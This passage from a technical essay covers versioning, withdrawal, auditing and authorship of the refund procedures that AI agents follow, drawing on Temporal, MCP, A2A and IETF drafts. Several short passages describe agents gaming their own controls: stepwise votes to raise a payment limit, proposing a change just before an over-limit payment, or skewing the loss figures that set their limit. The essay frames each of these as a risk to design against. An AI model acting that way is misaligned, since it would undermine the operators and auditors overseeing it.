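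If the refund session were an auto-upgrade run, the new code would require a person to approve the €400 offer, but the history would show that the agent had made it directly. Programmers can prevent the resulting error with a patch, a branch in the new code that treats older runs differently. A patch could keep the €500 limit for sessions opened before 14:00. But an auditor who saw only the new program's version number would expect a €250 limit, so the log also needs the hash of the procedure that the program applied.

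Temporal's recommendations depend mainly on how long a run lasts:

| Type of run | Typical duration | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Order processing | Minutes | Pinned |
| Subscription billing | Days | Auto-upgrade |
| AI agent or chatbot | Weeks | Pinned, with upgrades at checkpoints |
| Compliance audit | Months | Auto-upgrade with patches |

At a checkpoint, a run ends and a new one takes over its work with a fresh history. Chavis (2026), in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, presents upgrades at checkpoints as a solution for AI agents that sleep for weeks between interactions. An agent can detect that a newer version exists, finish what it is doing and switch at its next checkpoint. This is a vendor's advice, not a test result, but it suits a shopping agent that deals with the same shop for months, because the agent can finish any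 refund before changing versions.

Temporal advises against checkpoints for compliance audits because such audits need the full history. An agent that handles disputed refunds pauses for long periods and has a history that matters, so its operator should archive each run's history at the checkpoint and include a hash of that history in the next run.

Pinning a run doesn't fix everything an auditor might expect it to. Temporal warns that a pinned run on Amazon's Lambda service needs the address of a specific version of the function, because the code behind an unversioned address can change during the run. The code may also call a language model that its provider has since updated. Pinning is also one operator's technical setting, so it doesn't show what the other side agreed to.

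### The steps of a change

A planned change to the refund limit could go through these steps:

1. Proposal: someone describes the problem and drafts the new wording.
2. Comparison: the shop lists every difference between the two texts and finds a case for each in which they lead to different verdicts. It can also run last month's sessions through the conformance check under both texts. If the verdict changes for 60 sessions out of 1,000, somebody should read those 60.
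3. Tests: the shop updates the published test cases and runs them against its agent, its routines and its payment server.
4. Approval: the people with authority over the procedure sign the new hash.
5. Notice: the shop announces the text, its hash, the time when it takes effect and what will happen to open sessions.
6. Overlap: new sessions use the new version, while older ones finish under the old version.
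7. Withdrawal: when the last of those sessions has closed, the shop's systems stop accepting the old hash.
8. Archiving: the shop stores the old text with its test cases and the record of the change.

A shop could also introduce the new version gradually. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* includes a command that sends a small share of new runs, such as 5%, to new code. Two customers who complain in the same minute may then face different refund limits. The signed statements would show which version applied to each customer, but the shop should decide beforehand whether it can justify the difference.

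Advance notice gives other operators time to prepare, but also time to exploit the old rules. If the shop announces on Monday that its limit will fall on Friday, customers' agents can open thousands of sessions on Thursday to secure the €500 limit. Clause 3 lets them keep asking questions until payment, and no clause limits how long a session may stay open before an offer. The shop could allow only one session per item and close sessions that haven't led to an offer within, say, 14 days. Both rules would need to be in the text from the start.

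The usual conventions for version numbers don't distinguish well between harmless and important changes. Under the rules that Hardman describes for Aries, adding an optional field to a message requires only a new minor version, and an agent with an older minor version should ignore fields it doesn't recognise. Suppose the shop adds an optional field to its offers that makes payment conditional on the buyer returning the machine by Friday. A customer's agent with the older version would ignore the field and accept an offer without knowing the deadline. When money is involved, agents should agree on a new version whenever a change could affect anyone's rights.

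Old versions also need a separate archive, because software for running programs normally deletes them. Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection* describes a version as "drained" once all its pinned runs have closed. When an operator adds a 101st version to a deployment on Temporal's cloud service, the server deletes the record of the oldest drained version that no program still uses. The operator can recreate the record later by starting a program with the same name and build number. But the name and build number are only labels, so an auditor also needs a stored copy of the original code and its hash.

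### Withdrawing a dangerous version

Suppose the shop discovers at 10:00 that its refund procedure lets a customer's agent name any bank account for the payment, and that thieves are exploiting this. It publishes a corrected version within minutes, but every session opened earlier is still tied to the faulty one. The thieves may have opened hundreds of these sessions.

Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* describes the same problem with faulty code. The operator first stops new runs from using the bad version. Runs that are already pinned to it carry on until the operator moves, resets or terminates them. The right choice depends on whether a run has ended, whether it can safely start again and whether its data is intact. For the refunds, this could mean:

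| State of the session | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| No offer yet | Close it and start again under the corrected text |
| Offer made, no payment yet | Honour the offer, but pay only to the card used for the purchase |
| Money already sent to another account | Ask the bank to recall it and check the other sessions of the same customer |

Temporal also warns operators to reset finished runs only once, because each repeat of the command starts them again. Restarting a refund run could send the same refund twice unless the payment server rejects repeated payment numbers.

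Before sorting its sessions, the shop has to stop payments. A clause that keeps every session under its original version would forbid this, so it needs an exception that lets the shop suspend a version by publishing a signed notice with the version's hash, the time and the reason. During a suspension, the agents could still exchange questions and hand cases to the refunds team, but the payment server would refuse to pay. Suspension is safer than an immediate migration because old sessions don't have to fit a new text. The server should also refuse to pay if it can't reach the list of suspended versions. Otherwise, a thief could keep payments going by blocking access to the list.

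A shop could misuse this exception to back out of generous offers. The text should therefore limit a suspension to a few days and require the shop to honour offers that the fault didn't affect. An auditor would use the faulty text to judge payments made before the notice, and would treat any payment during the suspension as a breach.

### MCP's year of notice

A shop can replace its own refund procedure in a day, but changes to a shared standard take longer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one such standard, had no general rule for removing features until 2026. According to the proposal that led to the rule, MCP's developers added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025 and removed it in June, one release later, without a warning period. Other features had been marked "deprecated" with no end date. Large companies that used MCP described having to support old versions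 indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt".

The Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* now distinguishes between active, deprecated and removed features. Anyone who wants to deprecate a feature has to give reasons, explain what users should do instead and specify a waiting period of at least twelve months. The period begins when the maintainers release the version that first marks it as deprecated. Once the period ends, they may remove the feature but don't have to. If the feature poses an active security risk that can't be fixed in place, they can shorten the period to as little as ninety days.

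The ninety-day policy covers only the removal of an MCP feature from the common specification, on which many other operators' software depends. A shop can still turn off a dangerous feature on its own servers the same afternoon. The policy therefore isn't really comparable to the case of the faulty refund procedure, for which ninety days would be far too long.

The maintainers haven't removed anything under the policy yet. Model Context Protocol's registry of deprecated features lists 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date for most of them. The proposal notes that developers who rarely update could miss the year's warning if the official toolkits support only the latest revision, because they could go straight from a toolkit that predates the warning to one that no longer includes the feature. It suggests that the toolkits support every revision from at least the past twelve months.

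The revision that introduced the policy also removed MCP's sessions and opening handshake without such a waiting period. According to the MCP proposal for the change, the maintainers considered making the handshake optional but rejected this because every client and server would have to maintain two designs. Alexander (2026) argues in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that client programs still hadn't agreed on what a session meant after more than a year. Servers may continue to support older clients, so the break mainly affects operators whose partners drop the old version first.

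### A2A's move to version 1.0

Version 1.0 of A2A includes several changes that are incompatible with version 0.3. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists them. For example, the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", parts of messages lost the "kind" tag that identified their type, and the agent's address moved within its Agent Card.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports tests of an old and a new client with three servers: an old one, a new one, and a new one with a compatibility mode switched on. Five of the six pairs worked. The old client failed with the standard new server because it couldn't find the address in the Agent Card, so it never sent a message. The compatibility mode is off by default, and operators have to set it up in both the card and the server. If an operator upgrades without doing this, partners that still use the old version won't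 be able to connect.

The test used a program that replied to every message with the same greeting, so it doesn't show how well longer tasks or payments work when messages are translated between versions. The post also mentions that Google's Gemini Enterprise platform stores its own copy of an agent's card, which the operator has to update separately. The official toolkits don't change at the same time. The JavaScript one reached a stable 1.0 release in July 2026, four months after the specification was final.

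If the shop's server converts an old message into the new format, the customer's signature matches only the original. For audits, the shop should therefore store the message exactly as it arrived, along with the converted version. The auditor's software also needs to be able to read both formats, or it may report a valid "working" message as an unknown step.

### Procedures that nobody can change

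More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and each additional one makes the next incompatible change harder. The oldest Internet protocols show how hard change can become. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) explains that a protocol can ossify, or become nearly impossible to change, even if its designers planned for new versions. If nobody uses the mechanism for introducing changes, programmers don't notice that their software handles it badly, and the first real change breaks many systems at once.

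Every packet of the Internet Protocol begins with a version number, but the number turned out not to be a workable way to select between versions. To send the newer IPv6 over Ethernet, engineers had to mark it with a different code outside the packet. In the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, some servers couldn't handle an extension mechanism, so other software switched it off when communicating with them. This workaround kept the faulty servers in use until 2019, when operators jointly removed it on a "flag day". The removal took an enormous amount of coordination, and most users lost access to a small number of sites.

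Email has had less trouble because new header fields appear so often that mail programs have to handle ones they don't recognize. Thomson and Pauly therefore recommend using the mechanisms for change regularly. Where real changes are rare, software can simulate them by "greasing", in which one side occasionally offers a meaningless option that the other should ignore.

Greasing would work well for the refund agents. When the customer's agent lists the hashes it accepts, it could add a random number of the same length. A correct shop agent would ignore the unknown value, while a faulty one would fail while the stakes are low. But greasing tests only a small part of the mechanism, and wouldn't show whether the shop's payment server can apply a new limit.

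Language models may make ossification less of a problem, since an agent can read a new version of the procedure and write a routine for it in minutes. But the operator still has to test the routine, update its payment server and get approval. If those tasks take weeks, partners will ask to keep the old version.

### Near-copies that nobody can survey

Frequent changes keep a procedure easy to change, but each one adds another version. If 50 shops each adapt the same refund procedure and revise it monthly, they produce 600 versions a year. Agents that write their own procedures, as in Agora's demonstration, could add many more. An auditor can check any single session against its hash, but will struggle to tell whether refunds have become stricter across the industry, or which other versions share a fault found in one.

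Supporting many versions also burdens operators. Hardman advises agents to accept every minor version back to the first unless this is insecure or extremely complicated, but acknowledges that maintaining each one separately can be impractical.

The shops could share most of the text and put the items that vary, such as the limit and the deadline, in a short separate sheet. The statement that opens a session would then include the hashes of the main text and the sheet. The 600 versions would perhaps have only five different main texts between them, which an auditor could read in a day, and a program could compare the numbers in the sheets. Running the same test cases on each main text would also reveal many differences, although two texts that give the same results on every test may still differ in cases the tests don't cover.

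The shops can also keep a registry that shows whether each version is active, due for withdrawal or withdrawn. The Agentic AI Foundation gives companies similar advice about the connectors that link their agents to other systems. An archive of thousands of versions does little harm if only a few are in use and the others are easy to find.

### Agents that change their own rules

So far, people at the shop have decided on each change, but agents could also propose and adopt changes themselves while a system is running. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) presents a method for this in systems where the agents belong to parties with competing interests, and where nobody can look inside the agents or rely on them to follow the rules.

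The method uses several levels of rules. The lowest level governs the agents' ordinary interactions, which in Artikis's example involve sharing a resource. Designers specify which parts of these rules the agents may change. A higher level governs how an agent proposes a change and how the others decide on it, for example by voting. Further levels can govern changes to the voting rules.

Artikis also separates permission from institutional power, which is the ability to make something count under the rules. In the refund case, the shop's agent had no permission under the €250 text to offer €400 without approval, but it may still have had the power to make an offer that binds the shop. Similarly, an agent may have the power to put a change to the procedure into effect even when doing so breaks a rule.

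To stop agents from changing too much, Artikis treats each possible set of rules as a point in a space and measures the distance between points. For the refund procedure, a simple measure could be

d = |L − 250| / 50 + |T − 30| / 10

where L is the limit in euros and T is the number of days in which a buyer can make a request. If the higher-level rules allow changes up to d = 1, the agents could raise the limit to €300 and keep the 30 days. They could not also extend the period to 35 days, because d would be 1.5. The measure should start from the last text that people approved. If it started from the current text, the agents could raise the limit by €50 at a time and reach €500 in five votes.

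Artikis worked with formal rules that a program could execute, not with language models, which might misunderstand a proposal or persuade each other to accept a bad one. An agent could also propose raising the payment limit just before making a payment that would exceed it. The shop can reduce this risk by applying changes only to sessions opened after the vote. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues want an authority to settle its rules before it knows whom they will affect.

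An auditor of such a system has to check both whether the agents followed the rules and whether they had validly adopted them. For each change, the record should therefore include:

1. The hash of the higher-level rules in force at the time, and of any text that people had approved as the starting point.
2. The proposal, with the identity of the agent that made it and the reasons it gave.
3. Each signed vote, and the result of any check, such as the distance calculation.
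4. The complete new text and its hash, because an auditor shouldn't have to reconstruct it from a series of amendments.
5. The exact point at which the new text took effect. If it applied to open sessions, each of them also needs a new statement signed by both agents, with the running number of the last message under the old text.

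## Deciding who may set a procedure and who answers for it

The shop wrote its refund procedure alone, and a customer's agent could either accept it or shop elsewhere. A marketplace could instead write one procedure for all the shops that sell through it, or the shop's and customer's agents could negotiate their own, as Agora's agents did without any person reading the result. The choice of author affects who can object to a clause before it applies, who can change it afterwards, and who loses money when agents follow a bad clause.

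### Six possible authors

| Author | Who can object in advance | Who can change the text | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, such as the shop | Its own staff; outsiders can only refuse to deal | The operator | The shop if a clause is too generous, the customer if it is too strict |
| Both operators jointly | Each of them | Both together | Whichever of them the clause disadvantages |
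| A platform | Its own staff; shops and customers can complain or leave | The platform | The shops and customers |
| A standards body | Anyone who takes part in its discussions | Its maintainers or members | Operators that adopted the standard, and their customers |
| A regulator | Those whom it consults | The regulator or the legislature | The businesses it regulates, and their customers |
| The agents | Nobody, unless an operator keeps a veto | The agents | Their operators and customers |

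The last column shows who bears a loss if the text doesn't assign it to anyone. A court may later shift the loss to someone else, depending on the country and the contract.

In most of these arrangements, the author can escape at least part of the loss. The shop will soon notice if its limit is too high, because it pays the refunds. It is less likely to notice that 30 days is too short for a fault that usually appears in the sixth week, because the buyers bear that cost. A platform that writes rules for others may bear neither cost. The parties can correct this in the text, for example with a clause requiring the platform to compensate shops for losses from rules it imposed, and another under which any ambiguity counts against whoever drafted it.

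Joint authorship gives each side a veto over changes to the procedure, including repairs. For example, the customer's operator can refuse to close a loophole it profits from. A jointly written procedure should therefore let either side stop opening new sessions under it, and suspend payments if someone is exploiting a fault.

A platform can enforce its own procedure more easily than most authors can, because it often runs the payment system and keeps the logs. But one company then writes the rules, applies them and holds the evidence, so the shops should keep their own signed copies.

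Several organisations may set the rules for a single case. In the *CXBench* example of the faulty cash machine, the bank chooses whether to require written confirmation of a complaint, and if it does, US rules require it to tell the customer. A standards body may have defined the message format, and a platform may have decided which cases need a person's approval. The procedure should name the organisation that set each clause and the office that can change it, because knowing who published the document isn't enough if the customer never receives the notice.

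### When an agent writes the text

An agent can draft a procedure in seconds, but the draft becomes the shop's rule only when someone with authority adopts it. The IETF has dealt with an agent-written text of a humbler kind. Orie Steele, who co-chaired a meeting there in July 2026, had an AI agent compile the minutes from human notes, the chat and the slides. The result, the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), is a draft for the chairs and participants to correct, and the chairs are responsible for the final version. (A BoF, short for "birds of a feather", is an exploratory meeting.)

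For a refund procedure, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. The agent labels its text as a proposal. Until someone approves it, the agent may use it only for exchanges that commit nobody to anything, such as questions about a product.
2. A program runs the published test cases and lists every difference from the last approved text.
3. A person with authority over refunds reads the differences and signs the new hash, using a key that the agent can't reach.
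4. The shop adds the hash to the versions its agent may accept in new sessions.

Without the separate key, an auditor couldn't tell the manager's approval from the agent's own decision. The key also lets the customer's agent check, before it opens a session, that a person at the shop adopted the text.

The shop's agent might still sign a session under a text that nobody had approved. By Artikis's distinction between permission and power, the agent had no permission to use the text, so it broke the shop's internal rules. But if the shop gave it a key that signs for the shop and never announced any restriction, making the customer bear the loss would be unfair. A public list of approved hashes reduces this risk for both sides.

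Managers may also see an unapproved text in the logs for months and neither approve nor reject it. To avoid a dispute about whether their silence meant consent, the shop could make every proposal lapse after a week.

A person can approve ten new texts a year, but probably not 600. The shop could let its agents write only short supplements that begin with the hash of the approved procedure, as Agora allows. A supplement might set field names and the order of questions, and the approved text would prevail in any conflict. A program could reject supplements that mention amounts or deadlines. It would be less reliable at noticing when a harmless-looking sentence changes the meaning of "item", so a person should still read a sample of the supplements.

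### Approving changes in advance

The shop can also approve a range of future changes when it approves the text. Its refunds manager might sign the following plan together with the €250 text:

1. The limit may move between €150 and €300, by at most €25 a month.
2. It may move only if losses on the last 1,000 refunds have left a stated range.
3. Every new version must pass the published test cases.
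4. A new version applies only to sessions that open after its publication.
5. The plan expires after a year, and any other change needs a new signature.

Each new text should include the hash of the plan, so that an auditor can check whether the change was within the permitted range and whether the loss figures justified it. Artikis's distance measure limits only the size of a change, while this plan also requires evidence that the change is needed.

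With such a plan, the shop can respond to losses within an hour instead of waiting for a meeting. The manager also sets the conditions before knowing which customers will gain or lose, as procedural regularity requires.

The main risk is that changes interact. A manager might approve limits of up to €300 and, separately, approve request periods of up to 60 days, without considering what happens if both reach their maximum. The shop can test all four combinations of extremes for two adjustable numbers, but ten numbers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the worst result may lie between the extremes. A plan should therefore cover only a few numbers.

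Someone could also manipulate the loss figures that trigger a change. If the refund agent both pays the refunds and classifies the losses, it can influence its own limit. The shop should take the figures from its payment records and have a different program calculate them.

### What five agent standards leave out

Fifty shops that share a refund procedure need some way to decide on changes together. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked whether five agent standards provide for such decisions. They looked for six features in the specifications as of June 2026:

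1. Membership: rules for admitting, inviting and removing participants and for assigning roles.
2. Deliberation: a structured way to make, challenge and answer arguments.
3. Voting: a way to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds.
4. Preserved dissent: minority positions stay in the record of the decision.
5. Human escalation: conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person.
6. Audit and replay: a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision.

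A standard received two points for full support of a feature and one for partial support, so the maximum was 12.

| Standard | Main purpose | Score | Partial credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | 1 | Audit |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | 1 | Membership |
| ACP | Structured messages | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| ANP | Routing messages | 0 | Nothing |
| ERC-8004 | Public registries of agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | 2 | Membership, audit |

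None of the five fully supported any feature, and all five lacked voting, preserved dissent and escalation to a human. The features that earned partial credit were limited. An agent joins A2A by publishing an Agent Card, and nobody admits or removes it. ACP lets agents propose, accept, reject and counter, which is enough for two parties to bargain but not for a group to debate. ERC-8004 has a tamper-evident history only because it runs on a blockchain.

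Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP a point for audit partly because its sessions kept track of a connection, but the July revision has since removed those sessions. Their other reason, that tool calls return structured results, still holds. Their paper is also unclear about which version of the specification they examined. It refers to "MCP v1.1" with a schema from November 2025, while its reference list gives June 2025 as the latest protocol version. MCP names its versions by date, so an auditor who looked for version 1.1 would not find it.

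The score of zero for human escalation seems too strict for MCP. Its elicitation feature lets a server request input from a person while a tool is running. Kang and Diponegoro don't count this feature because MCP doesn't define when a decision has to go to a person, but by their own scale, a mechanism without conditions should earn partial credit. The shop's payment server could use elicitation to get the approval that clause 6 requires. The procedure would set the condition, any amount over €250, and specify who may answer.

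One could argue that a wire protocol shouldn't contain such features at all, just as the postal service doesn't define how a club votes by letter. A participant in the IETF meeting raised a similar objection to a new session protocol, asking why it was better to build in context management than to leave it to the programs at either end. Kang and Diponegoro partly agree, since they call governance a missing layer above the current standards and deliberately didn't score what operators can build on top.

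In one example, a group of five agents has to decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements. The group admits a security reviewer as a sceptic, who challenges the design because nobody has shown that it encrypts stored data. The agents vote without seeing each other's votes, the record includes the reviewer's dissent, and the case goes to a vice-president if the group's average confidence is below 0.6. MCP or A2A could carry all these messages, but software that implements only those standards couldn't check whether a vote was valid.

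The reply is right about most of the rules. A refund between two parties needs no vote, and no single quorum would suit every group. CHAP, the proposal for recording human decisions, already handles votes and escalations above the wire protocol. But if every group records votes in its own format, auditors will need different software for each. A common format for votes and dissent would help them, and each procedure could still set its own quorum. A2A's extensions would be a natural place for this format, although Kang and Diponegoro found in June that nobody had proposed a governance extension.

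Their list omits the version of the rules under which a group decided. Without knowing which majority those rules required, an auditor who sees three votes in favour out of five can't tell whether the proposal passed. Their sample audit entry also uses an HMAC, a code computed with a shared secret key, where it should have a digital signature. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge it, so it can't prove to an outsider who cast a vote.

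### Who decides on the shared standards

The Linux Foundation hosts both MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, and A2A, which Google developed. Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but its maintainers decide whether to accept it. An organization that disagrees with a decision can argue against it, use the notice period to adapt, or keep the old version as long as its partners support it.

The IETF may add a standard of its own. Feng wrote the session requirements for agentproto, a proposed working group whose supporters met in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The slides for that meeting, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), include a draft charter with three kinds of output:

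1. A protocol for opening, maintaining and ending sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. It should survive server failures and handle voice, text and data together.
2. A framework that describes how this protocol fits with others for identity, security and transport.
3. Documents on use cases, on gaps in the existing standards and on requirements.

MCP and A2A could run on top of the session protocol, but the IETF group could not direct either project. The draft charter also excludes agents' behaviour and decision-making, as well as "tool-specific business logic". So even if the group meets its whole charter, the shop will still have to write its own refund rules. At most, the group could give the shop a standard place to put the procedure's hash when a session opens.

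In non-binding shows of hands, participants supported forming a group by 154 to 51 and considered the IETF the right place by 158 to 30, but they rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. Some wanted to concentrate on passing context between organisations, others wanted to drop the framework, and one asked for signals that would help applications detect misuse.

In the IETF minutes, one participant pointed out that the charter promises auditability, although sessions end and credentials expire. An audit is only worthwhile if someone can still identify who was responsible for the agent, so the participant asked whether the group would treat durable ownership as a missing building block. Another asked whether the framework would specify who is legally liable for an agent. The minutes record no answer to either question. Until a standard covers these questions, the shop and the customer's operator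 can put their full legal names and company registration numbers in the opening statement, since these will usually remain traceable much longer than a key.

### Evidence in several organisations

A second proposed IETF group would deal with audits. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argues that system logs, traces and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but that no common method connects what a user wanted, who delegated the task, what permissions the agents had and what they did, especially when several organisations are involved. The IETF scheduled a meeting in San Francisco in November 2026 to discuss the proposal, including the difference between logging and auditing.

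*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user can't find out which.

Like Feng's, their draft is an individual contribution without IETF endorsement. It has the user's software record instructions and approvals, agents record their actions and whatever they delegate, and services record requests as received. The services' records are particularly useful because they don't depend on what an agent claims to have sent. A shared identifier links all the records, and an audit service independent of the agents signs and stores them. In the flight example, an auditor could then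 follow the word "cheap" from one organisation to the next and see where it disappeared.

Agents could instead exchange records over their existing connection and each keep their own store. This is simpler, but it requires more trust in the operators. Neither version helps if a service refuses to record what it received or if all the parties collude.

The draft's example records show what an agent had permission to do and until when, but they don't name the governing procedure. That could produce the wrong verdict on the coffee machine. Suppose the shop cut its agent's payment permission from €500 to €250 at 14:00, when it published the new text. The auditor checks each action against the authorization in force at the time, so it would report the €400 payment at 14:05 as a breach, even though the signed opening statement entitled the customer to a refund under the €500 text. Both findings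 could be correct, since the agent would have exceeded its internal authority while keeping the shop's promise. The conflict doesn't arise if the payment server takes the limit from each session's governing text.

Legal duties to keep records don't necessarily close this gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, as requiring transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. Kang and Diponegoro cite the EU AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and US guidance on banks' models as requiring auditability, human oversight and accountability. These are general aims, and operators have to work out which records achieve them. The logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act is also general, so a log might satisfy it without identifying the version of an interaction procedure.

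### What an auditor may see

An auditor needs evidence, but the shop or its customers may have good reasons to keep it private. The conversation about the coffee machine could include the buyer's address and photos of a kitchen, and the shop won't want competitors to see how its agent decides what to offer.

The customer has to accept the refund procedure, so it shouldn't be secret from them. The shop's secrets are more likely to be in its fraud checks, its agent's instructions and its bargaining strategy. An auditor checking only whether a payment exceeded €250 doesn't need to see any of these.

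If the auditor has to check one clause of a confidential document, the shop can hash each clause separately, with a random number added, and combine the hashes in a tree like a public log's. The shop can then disclose that clause alone and prove that it belongs to the document. But another clause might contain an exception to it. If an exception could change the verdict, the auditor should read the whole document in confidence, and can quote only the relevant clause in the public report.

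For personal data, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation in the public log and keeping the content elsewhere. Operators can encrypt sensitive details so that only a named auditor can read them. They can also use a different identifier with each service, because a single identifier would let companies combine their records and follow a buyer from shop to shop. Even a hash reveals that some interaction took place at a certain time, which could be sensitive for a clinic's patients.

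The procedure contains no personal data, so the shop can keep it indefinitely, but it should delete the buyer's address and photographs when it no longer needs them. The hash will remain in the public log. If the shop added a long random number to the record before hashing it, and deletes that number too, nobody can practically use the hash to test guesses about the content. If the shop keeps the opening statement, an auditor can still find out which text governed the session, but not whether the agents followed it. The shop should therefore wait until the deadline for complaints has passed before deleting this data.

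### Texts that one side imposes

The signature on an opening statement proves that an agent accepted a text, but not that its operator had a real choice. A small shop that depends on a large marketplace will probably accept whatever procedure the marketplace publishes.

Fixed versions give the shop some protection. The marketplace can't change the terms halfway through a session or later deny what they were, and anyone with access to the archive can see whether successive versions became harsher. But a precise text also helps the marketplace, which can point to a clause and refuse to discuss the circumstances. Hashing the terms doesn't make them fairer; for that, the shops need bargaining power, competing marketplaces or a regulator that sets minimum terms.

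Keeping a record of dissent could be useful where the shops do have a say. If three of fifty shops warn that a shared text would leave buyers with dangerous machines, the group can store their warning with the hash of the version it adopts. If a machine later catches fire, an investigator could see that the majority had known about the risk. Shops that expect such an investigation might also be more cautious about what they put in writing.

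### When everyone follows a bad rule

In the case of the recalled coffee machine, both agents follow the procedure. The buyer's agent asks for a refund on day 40, and the shop's agent refuses because clause 7 allows refunds only within 30 days. An auditor would mark the refusal "permitted", even though the buyer would still have a machine that can catch fire.

An agent's operator should answer for whether the agent followed the procedure, and whoever approved a clause should answer for the results of following it. At the shop, the same company is responsible for both. On a marketplace, if the shop's agent did exactly what the marketplace required, the buyer's complaint should go to the marketplace. This is another reason to name an owner for every clause.

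Clause 9 doesn't help the buyer, because it sends the refunds team only cases that the text doesn't cover, and clause 7 covers late requests. The shop could add a clause requiring its agent to refer a case to a person whenever following the text would endanger someone. The shop's agent couldn't pay on its own, so a customer's agent couldn't get around the limit by inventing a danger. The customer's agent could still flood the refunds team with false alarms, and the shop might have to restrict customers whose agents did this repeatedly.

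The shop should also count results by clause. If its agent refused thirty requests for recalled machines in a month, all under clause 7, the clause's owner should receive that figure with the conformance report. An auditor could then check when the owner learned of the problem and how long the clause stayed in force afterwards.
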